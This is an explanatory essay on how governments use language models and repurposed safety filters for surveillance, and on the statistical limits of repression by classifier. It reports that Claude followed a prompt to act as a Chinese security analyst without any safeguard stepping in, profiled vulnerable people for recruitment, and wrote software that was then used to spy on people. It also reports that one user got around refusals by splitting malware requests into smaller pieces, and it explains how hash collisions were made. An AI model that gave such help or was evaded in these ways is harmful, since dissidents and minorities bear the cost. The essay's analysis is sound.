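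The state security bureau used Claude mainly to write reports on targets it had already chosen. Claude produced a daily briefing on dissidents and civil society groups abroad, using a government template that described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they look like scouting for a physical operation. They are a form of transnational repression, in which a government surveils, threatens or coerces critics and communities abroad. No public evidence shows that anybody used the information at the events.

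The bureau wrote a manual for its procedure, which included a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus. In one of the three operations, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Other Chinese users also had Claude both label people and write text. One, whom Anthropic describes as aligned with the government, extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to find people with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude picked out people who had money troubles, were separated from their families or had lost faith in their cause, and scored them by how approachable they seemed. The user looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could pressure. Claude then drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, but refused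 requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. The units had joined the new Syrian army and China regards them as terrorists, but the same user was also monitoring Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for state security and not an officer.

Another operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. The template for these files had a heading for *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), facts that officials could use as leverage. According to Anthropic, a single office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts.

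One user, whom Anthropic identified with medium confidence as a government contractor, had Claude score foreign news articles by political sensitivity. The system handled only about 15 to 30 articles a day. One person could read that many, so the user probably gained more from having Claude translate, rephrase and format the articles than from the scores.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes earlier cases that involved less elaborate research. One user asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI said this looked like the work of individuals, not of institutions that had adopted its models on a large scale. The manual from the state security bureau suggests that at least one institution had adopted language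 models on that scale by 2026, but the two companies have different users, so comparing them cannot establish a trend.

Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind an account that built files on members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Users linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, also collected data from more than 500 social media channels. They grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, apparently to tailor propaganda to them.

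### Building the software

Two Iranian units used Claude to analyse posts and to build tools for a central case-management system called Arman. A file in Arman contains a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". The file therefore links a category to an identifiable person and to what officials plan to do about that person, as the Dutch population cards did after clerks had marked them.

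One of the units has seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It used Claude to build a new interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, and it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from them. If a tweet averages 60 tokens, GPT-6 Luna could read all the tweets for about 93 cents, not counting instructions. This kind of analysis usually maps who replies to or reposts whom, so an account may be on the list because of its connections. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the tweets came from or how many of the 39 belonged to people active in the opposition, so the list's precision is unknown.

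The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that collected the identities of social network users in bulk. The unit also built programs to unmask users of a messaging service and to find the person behind a phone number.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts and has high confidence that the units behind them belonged to, or worked with, Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces, partly because they responded to assignments from senior officials. The larger unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but that figure does not show how many of them it found with Claude's help. Staff elsewhere in the system used the tools on Iranians, but Anthropic describes no arrest that resulted.

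Claude refused when the units openly asked for profiles or propaganda, but it agreed to many of their requests for software. A page that displays a person's file may look like any other web development job. Another Iranian user was building malware to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's obviously malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces over smaller sessions.

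The largest system in the report is Lakana 360, from Mali. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build it for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people to the national biometric register.

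Lakana 360 can also generate a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to get around the requirement. The component that generates the dossiers no longer requires a warrant by default, and the data can be kept indefinitely.

The consultant used Claude to design and write this software. Anthropic says at one point that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers", but the report's overview says that Claude did not analyse them. The ban stopped the consultant from getting more help with the code, but it left the system running because the platform uses language models installed on the intelligence service's own premises.

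Lakana 360 is more worrying than the S2T pilot because it is deployed and has access to a whole country's communications. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security forces detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Nobody has publicly connected any of those cases to Lakana 360, and the authorities had ways to find prominent opponents before the system existed.

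Other systems may never have been built. One user in OpenAI's October 2025 cases, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when certain people were travelling. The proposal did not define "Uyghur-related" or "high-risk". ChatGPT helped draft the text but did not build the tool, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used it. Officials with access to both sets of records could match them using an ordinary database, without a language model.

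Another user wanted project plans and advertising for a social media "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a program to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. C4ADS found the same term, "key persons", in Chinese procurement records. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

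### Models that run on the state's own computers

A provider can't ban a state that runs a model on its own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to silence critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned using AI, mostly open-weight models on local machines, to monitor and profile people. In one report, the user claimed that teams in a single province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, which it saw only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the report.

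The same user had also asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators found the campaign's hashtags and cartoons online.

This case has more evidence of harm than most. According to the user's reports, harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI verified that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, although it could not establish that the campaign's false complaints were the reason. But the harm came largely from the work of hundreds of staff, who forged documents, used thousands of fake accounts and visited critics' home towns. The reports don't show how much the local models helped to choose the targets.

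The most direct claims that language models have led to arrests concern the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation published in March 2025, reports that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic. The army was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the model was in use yet.

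The unit already used smaller language models. One scanned surveillance data for Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking", a source said, and the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. Intelligence sources said the tools had greatly increased the number of arrests. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read translated conversations and choose suspects from a growing list. One source said a commander would sometimes simply want 100 arrests a month.

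A vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which lets the army hold someone without charge for six months at a time, so a classifier that flags angry words can supply grounds for detaining many people. The account relies on anonymous sources and gives no arrest figures that would let outsiders separate the models' effect from the war's. The army answered only that professionals oversee its use of technology in a rigorous process meant to ensure accurate intelligence.

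### Languages with little text online

Unit 8200 trained its own model partly because existing ones could not process the speech of the people it was listening to. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture that those models handled standard Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Models learn languages from text, and few transcripts of phone calls are on the internet, but the unit had its own. A source told +972 Magazine that a call in which someone tells a friend to come outside has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training.

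The limit Sayedoff described soon stopped applying to at least one dialect. In 2026, a Chinese user who knew no Arabic kept up conversations over several days using messages that Claude wrote in Syrian Arabic.

Chinese censors have a similar problem at home. In late 2025, ASPI judged that China's large commercial models, including DeepSeek's, performed poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Among its 1.4 billion people, China officially counts about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, some of whom don't speak or read their group's language. Companies therefore have little financial reason to improve their models in these languages, and filters built on the models miss much of what people write in them. Some employers advertise for human reviewers who read Uyghur or Tibetan.

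The state is paying to close the gap. In 2023, the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing. The laboratory develops language models for all four languages, and one of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, follow trends and analyse sentiment in text, images and video. The laboratory also plans to cover countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, where many speakers of these languages live. In September 2025, the Tibet branch of China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers. These are research plans and purchases, and ASPI does not report how well the resulting systems work. Commercial models may also have improved since. In 2025, DeepSeek launched a government service platform that handles Uyghur and Kazakh.

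China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, has given officials more reason to monitor these languages. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity and claims authority over people of any nationality abroad. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that officials could treat peaceful advocacy for minority rights anywhere in the world as an offence against unity.

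Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing a law this broad. They also note that few people have examined AI's role, because many assume that the existing surveillance system only needs an updated list of banned content. The minority-language gap is a reason to doubt this, since a model that reads Tibetan badly will also be bad at applying a prompted category such as "undermines ethnic unity" to Tibetan text. Over time, the law could make this classification easier, because children taught in Mandarin may write more in the language that Chinese models handle best.

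### What companies can see

AI companies can examine only their own users' activity, and they publish only cases they catch. An official who avoids suspicious wording may escape notice, and one who uses a local model won't appear in the companies' records. Chinese officials who use ChatGPT or Claude are also an unusual group, because they have to evade the companies' regional restrictions, often through VPNs, even though Chinese models are easily available. The published cases therefore cannot show how common such use is or whether it is growing.

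The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Both companies have an interest in appearing vigilant, and OpenAI introduced its October 2025 cases with an argument for AI built on American democratic principles. Outsiders usually can't inspect the prompts. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites the Claude cases as evidence that AI saves time in compiling profiles, but it relies on Anthropic's account without independently confirming it. Some details have outside support, such as the S2T brochure and the hashtags from the campaign against Takaichi. Both companies also found users in China's security apparatus who were targeting Teacher Li.

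A company can see that a user asked its model to sort ten names, but not whether police later went to any of those people's homes. The lack of confirmed arrests in these cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

Governments that buy access openly may not show up in reports about banned accounts either. +972 Magazine reported that OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, but that the Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud service. The public learned of that purchase from journalists.

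## Can filters built for safety be turned against dissent?

A government needs people's writing to sort them with a language model, and many companies already have it. Email services, social networks and chatbot providers run classifiers over their users' messages and pictures to catch spam, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. These companies can block a message, close an account or tell the police. Critics argue that a government could turn such a filter against dissenters by changing little more than the category it detects.

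### What would have to change?

Filters built for safety can arguably be turned against dissent because a company that moderates content can already read it, runs a classifier over it, and keeps logs of which account sent what. The company can also block or report whatever the classifier flags. If the classifier follows a written policy, as some newer ones do, somebody can give it a new target by typing a new sentence. For example, a hotel chain could, in about a minute, change its filter for noise complaints into one for complaints about the manager.

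Each step holds for some systems and fails for others.

| Part of the system | What a safety filter already has | What a political target could still require |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Messages or pictures the company can read | A way around encryption, if the company cannot read them |
| Category | A written policy, a trained model or a list of known images | A new sentence, new examples or copies of the images sought |
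| Review | Staff who recognise abuse or fraud | Staff who recognise dissent, perhaps in another language |
| Identity | An account | A name and an address |
| Action | Blocking, and reports to child-protection bodies or police | A channel to the security services |

Many filters for abuse images check pictures against a list of fingerprints instead of a written description of what to block. Each fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes the picture. The same kind of filter could find copies of a banned poster or of a well-known photograph of the 1989 Tiananmen protests if their fingerprints were on the list. It could not recognise a new poster or a written complaint about the government.

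Human moderators may be harder to turn against dissent than software, because somebody would have to tell them what to look for, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators when *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined the risks of scanning private devices.

A legal order can remove some of these obstacles. Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers, wrote that the European Union, Britain and Australia already had laws that let them make companies retarget existing scanning. Governments can also order companies to identify senders. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, Indian rules from 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message if a court or an authorised official demands it. These orders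 are limited to serious offences, but those include offences against public order.

### Scanning on the user's device

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it, which leaves the company in between with no content to classify. Scanning on the device gets around this by checking the content before encryption or after decryption. Supporters point out that the message still travels encrypted. Abelson and colleagues reply that this hardly matters once software has searched it, and they call the practice bulk interception spread across everybody's devices.

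Apple proposed the first concrete design in August 2021. It covered only photos that users were uploading to iCloud Photos, the company's online storage. Apple (2021) explained the steps in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The phone would compare each photo's fingerprint with an encrypted list of known abuse images, without learning whether it matched, and attach an encrypted voucher to the photo. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Apple employees would check low-resolution copies before closing the account and reporting it to a child-protection organisation.

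The threshold of 30 matches guarded against false matches. When Apple ran 100 million innocent photos against the list, 3 of them matched. To be safe, the company assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos has about a 10% chance of containing even one false match, so 30 are extremely unlikely. But the threshold would not stop a government that had managed to put protest pictures on the list, because the matches would then be correct. It would protect only people who had fewer than 30 of those pictures.

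Apple had planned safeguards against that danger. The list would contain only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, and every user worldwide would receive the same list. 9to5Mac (2021) also reported that Apple promised to refuse any government request to add other images.

Abelson and colleagues doubted that these safeguards would hold. They asked what Apple would do if two governments, such as Russia and Belarus, worked together to submit a list. They also noted that Apple had given in to governments before. It had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and it had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Both cases make Apple's promise to refuse a weaker safeguard, although neither involved a filter.

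A hostile government might not have to change the list. Someone who understands how the fingerprints work can alter a harmless picture until its fingerprint matches that of an abuse image, then send it to a critic so that the critic's phone might report it. Within 48 hours after the code for Apple's algorithm was published, anonymous programmers had made pictures with matching fingerprints and released a tool for making more. Apple planned to catch such pictures with a second, secret fingerprint and human review. Neither check would help against people who send journalists real abuse images and then report the journalists, a form of harassment that already happens.

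Apple delayed the launch, then dropped the plan in December 2022. The following August, Apple (2023) explained in a letter to Sarah Gardner, head of the child-safety campaign Heat Initiative, that it had concluded it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. Apple also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to search for political activity or assist religious persecution. Two years earlier, it had answered that question partly by saying it would refuse to make such changes.

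### Child protection and the European Union

Gardner had written to Apple because she thought the plan could have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. She argued that detection also protects the privacy of the survivors whose abuse the pictures show. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020, according to Abelson and colleagues. They add that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to an investigation or a conviction, so the benefit is hard to measure.

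A list of fingerprints of known abuse images cannot catch a newly generated one. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that collects reports of such images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This strengthens the case for trained classifiers, but they are also easier to adapt to political material than a list of fingerprints.

The European Union has been arguing about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that would have allowed scanning of encrypted messages. An interim law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but it does not cover encrypted services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan under these rules.

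Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, says a judge would give that approval.

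What a filter is built to find affects how easily anyone could misuse it later. A filter for known images finds copies of those images, while a filter for grooming has to classify conversations by their meaning, as a filter for dissent would.

By the summer the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but that agreement now looks less secure. A document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reports that the German Bar Association warns this could open the way to scanning on devices. Reuter writes for netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns against the proposal. Dropping the protection would not oblige any company to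 scan encrypted messages, but a company that wanted to, or was under government pressure to, could no longer point to the exemption.

The talks were due to finish on 8 December. According to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026), the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children would be at risk without a quick agreement. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The campaigner Patrick Breyer published the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) the day before the member states' ambassadors met.

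Opponents also cite what happened when the previous interim law lapsed earlier in 2026. In June, Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the German federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports of abuse a month. This suggests that the flow of reports did not depend on the law. It is little evidence about whether scanning works, since companies may have kept scanning after the law lapsed.

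### Filters under government orders

China's Green Dam is an early example of a filter with a second purpose. In 2009 the government ordered that all personal computers sold in the country come with the software, which it advertised as a pornography filter. The program also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It did this with a list of keywords and needed no language model. It was also so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Abelson and colleagues call Green Dam the first system of its kind to be deployed at scale.

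Green Dam hid a political category behind a popular one, whereas democracies have widened their categories openly. France and Germany had for years required online services to remove Nazi material, and the EU then extended the duty to terrorist material in every member state. Terrorist propaganda is not dissent, and this change went through a legislature, but it shows that lawmakers add to such duties once companies have the staff and software to carry them out. "Terrorism" can also be interpreted broadly. A Chinese state security bureau, described earlier, used a template that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism.

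Officials can sometimes exploit a platform's filters by submitting false evidence, without giving the platform any order or changing its rules. The false complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo, described earlier, were one such attempt.

### AI companies and their critics

Chatbot providers can usually read their users' conversations, and some of those users are angry with the provider. In September 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI, and was trying to predict incidents, which he called a "pre-crime" approach.

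The evidence came from a podcast, a job advertisement and reports in other newspapers. In the podcast, recorded in 2025, a security manager at Anthropic described an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave an hour's warning that organisers had brought a protest forward, and the security team took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to move from reacting to threats to predicting and preventing them. The advertisement, from August 2026, was for a specialist to track global threats, and it listed activism alongside terrorism and crime.

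These sources show that Anthropic follows protests near its executives and offices and that its managers want to predict threats. They do not describe a classifier that scores critics, or a search of Claude conversations for people who oppose AI. The job description still raises concern because it lists activism next to terrorism, and an analyst following it could keep a file on someone who has only organised a lawful march.

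Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

In August *The San Francisco Standard* described a man whom Anthropic had reported to the police over a conversation with Claude. He had told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Boguslaw objects that the company reported someone for speech and then withheld the evidence. A message about a rifle and a named target is very different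 from criticism, though, and a company that ignored it would be taking a serious risk. Withholding the messages kept a private conversation out of police files, but it also left the police unable to judge whether the man was joking.

Such reports also involve people who haven't threatened the company, and countries other than the United States. *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?* (Khan, 2026) describes two more cases in which Claude flagged users for violent threats, one involving the police in Israel and the other the FBI and South Korea.

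Monitoring users may soon require fewer people. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate patterns across many users with little or no human involvement. It will start with cyber attacks on some of the company's products. If such a system worked and somebody later gave it a political target, fewer employees would be in a position to notice and object.

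A large chatbot provider is therefore closer than Apple ever was to having the system that the repurposing argument describes. It can read the content, has classifiers that follow instructions, knows which account wrote what, and already reports people to the police. It also has its own interest in knowing what its critics are planning. But the same monitoring uncovered the Iranian, Chinese and Malian surveillance projects described earlier, and Anthropic says its monitoring also found scams, cyber operations and biological misuse.

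### What would a state gain from someone else's filter?

Even if developers withheld safety filters, states could still classify text by machine, because they can run open-weight models on their own computers. A government that controls its country's platforms can run any filter it likes on those platforms.

A government cannot get access to messages on a foreign company's servers, or on a phone that encrypts them, by downloading software. A safety filter can provide that access because the company has already installed it where the messages are. It can also make searching much cheaper. A wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 on average in 2020, and Abelson and colleagues regard such expense as one of the ways democracies protect people from their governments. Repurposing is therefore most dangerous when a safety measure exposes content that nobody could read before, as scanning on devices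 would, and less dangerous when a company applies a better classifier to posts that are already public.

### Would the proposed protections work?

Categories are simplest to publish when they are written as sentences, because anyone can read them and object. But a vague word such as "extremism" can come to cover more even if nobody edits the text. A company cannot publish the pictures behind a list of abuse images, and it may also have to keep a model trained on them secret, since attackers can sometimes extract training data. Apple planned to publish a root hash, a single fingerprint for the entire list. Users could have used it to check that they had the official list and to notice when the list changed, but not to see what was on it.

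Apple also planned to let outside auditors confirm that every entry came from both child-protection organisations, but the auditors would not have seen the pictures. Even an auditor who saw them might miss a disguised entry, because Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter an abuse image so that its fingerprint also matches another picture, such as a photograph of a political rival.

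An auditor could test a filter's behavior without seeing any secret material. Suppose she runs the same 10,000 lawful political posts through it before and after every update, and the number it flags jumps from 20 to 600. She has good reason to think the category of content it flags has widened. The test covers only the kinds of dissent she thought to include, and it fails if the company gives her a different version from the one it runs on its users.

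Some filters can work without a link to identity. Apple kept a feature called Communication Safety, which warns children on their own devices when they are about to receive or send nude pictures. By 2023 it was on by default for all child accounts, and Apple does not get access to the pictures. To get a list of names from it, a government would first have to make Apple add a way to report them. But the police cannot find an abuser from an anonymous warning, so a filter meant to catch serious criminals needs the link to identity that makes it dangerous. The European Parliament's position limits the damage differently, by restricting whose messages a company may search.

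Appeals help people whom a filter has flagged by mistake. Apple's 2023 letter mentions innocent people on other platforms who got into trouble for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies, and a reviewer who looks at such a picture can correct the mistake. But when a filter is built to find criticism, a critic it flags correctly has no mistake to point to. She would first have to find out that she had been flagged, and then challenge the flagging of criticism itself in a court willing to overrule the government.

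## How far do errors limit repression by classifier?

A classifier that searches a whole population for a handful of people will mostly flag the wrong people. Some researchers think this limits what a repressive state can do with a classifier. Whether it does depends on whom the state is looking for and whether anyone in the government minds the mistakes.

### Rare acts and common traits

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising protests. A classifier with a recall of 90% finds 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 people who are not organisers, so only about 0.9% of the people it flags are organisers.

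The police can shorten the list by raising the threshold. Suppose recall then falls to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The list now holds 500 organisers and about 1,000 other people, a precision of 33%, but the police miss half the organisers.

The result is very different if the state goes back to the looser threshold and looks for members of a religious minority that makes up a tenth of the population.

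| Target among 10 million people | Threshold | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 protest organisers | Looser | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 protest organisers | Stricter | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| A minority of 100,000 | Looser | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| A minority of 1 million | Looser | 900,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

The classifier wrongly flags almost as many people when it looks for the large minority as when it looks for organisers. Precision rises because there are so many more people for it to find. The odds calculation used earlier for gardeners gives the same answer:

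odds that a flagged person is a target = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

At the looser threshold the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. The odds that a person belongs to the target group are 1 to 9,999 for organisers and 1 to 9 for the large minority. Being flagged multiplies these odds by 90, to about 0.009 to 1 and 10 to 1. For half the names on its list to be correct, a classifier with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 non-organisers, but one in ten people outside the minority.

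The real gap is probably wider, because the example assumes that both targets are equally easy to recognise. A state usually has records of many members of a minority to use for training, and names, language and home districts often reveal membership. It knows few organisers, and the people who will organise next month's protest may not have done anything unusual yet. The base-rate objection is therefore strong against predicting rare acts but weak against sorting people by group. It is also weaker for opinions that are fairly common. If 5% of the population had criticised the government online, 83% of the people the same classifier flagged would be critics.

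Police can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group in which organisers are more common. Suppose phone records place 50,000 people near a banned rally, and 500 of them helped to organise it. At the looser threshold, the classifier flags 450 organisers and 495 others, a precision of 48%. This works only after the rally, because beforehand the police don't know whose phones to look at.

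### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from their phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked. The classifier used 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones, and the analysts ran it on about 55 million phones.

They had only seven known couriers. They left out one courier at a time, trained the program on the other six and on phones chosen at random, and checked how high the program scored the one left out. For comparison they used 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed were innocent. The slides give the false positive rate at the threshold where the program misses half the couriers.

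| Method | False positive rate | Same rate among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives a figure of 99,000 false positives. The best version of the classifier on the slides would produce far fewer, but its list of suspects would still be poor. If there were 100 couriers in Pakistan, it would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be couriers.

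The 0.008% figure is also unreliable. It amounts to eight of the 100,000 test phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four people. The analysts had found the extra training phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Some of these phones may never have belonged to a courier, so the program may have partly learned to find people whose travel interested analysts.

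Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said the test would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested the model on the same records. The slides describe holding out each courier in turn, so that objection does not apply to the couriers. His other objection, that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model on, is harder to answer.

The analysts also ranked the phones by score. The agency already had 21 of the top 500 under surveillance, whereas 500 phones chosen at random would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. A result 33 times better than chance suggests that the scores were informative, but being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier.

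The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied to The Intercept (2015). He was already in a US database of terrorism suspects, so SKYNET did not create the suspicion, but its score could have seemed to confirm it. He may indeed have travelled like a courier, since his job took him to the same people. Lowering the program's error rate at spotting such travel would not have cleared him. The NSA declined to say how it used the results, so the public doesn't know whether anybody was harmed because of a SKYNET score.

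### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

A list that is 1% correct may still help an agency decide whom to watch, but a government that punishes everyone on it may make more enemies than it catches. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the ruler sets a low threshold for flagging people, the police punish many innocent people, who may turn against the regime, but if the threshold is high, real opponents go unnoticed and have time to organise.

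In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos imagines a system that finds 100 real threats and wrongly flags 100,000 other people. He argues that authoritarian rule depends on people believing they will be left alone if they obey, and those 100,000 have learned that they won't be. If one in a thousand of them became an active opponent, the regime would have 100 new opponents, as many as the threats it found.

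Anastasopoulos and Lian do not expect better engineering to remove the dilemma, because real threats will remain rare and people learn to avoid detection, such as by covering their faces, using coded language or moving from public posts to private chats. Beijing also judges local officials by how stable their areas are, which gives them reason to play down signs of unrest. Anastasopoulos adds that the officials' distorted reports then become training data for newer systems. The two researchers expect governments to swing between tightening and abrupt loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash".

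Anastasopoulos and Lian draw their main evidence from China. Since March 2022, large platforms there have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion, and to update the entry when the system changes. They interpret this as a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. The register shows that Beijing monitors the settings of commercial platforms, but is only indirect evidence about the thresholds that police use.

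They also point to the end of the "zero covid" policy. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without forbidden words. On 7 December, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. The sequence fits the idea of whiplash but is a weak test of it, because lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, including people whom no system had flagged, and people would have hated them even if every label had been correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves note that economic strain was also mounting.

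Another of their cases, the bank protests in Henan province earlier that year, did involve wrong labels. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could not use public transport. Codes turned red for uninfected bank customers who were planning to protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos counts these as false positives, but by his own account the purpose was to stop the protest, so no choice of threshold would have prevented them. The case is better evidence that officials will misuse a system for their own ends, and that public anger can sometimes make them stop.

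### Can self-censorship spoil the training data?

People who hide their views also make the next classifier worse. Suppose hotel guests were so afraid of the manager that they only called a noisy street "lively". Their reviews would contain few open complaints, so a model trained on them would do badly once the guests wrote what they thought.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, finds in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The problem is worst during political crises, when a ruler most needs accurate censorship.

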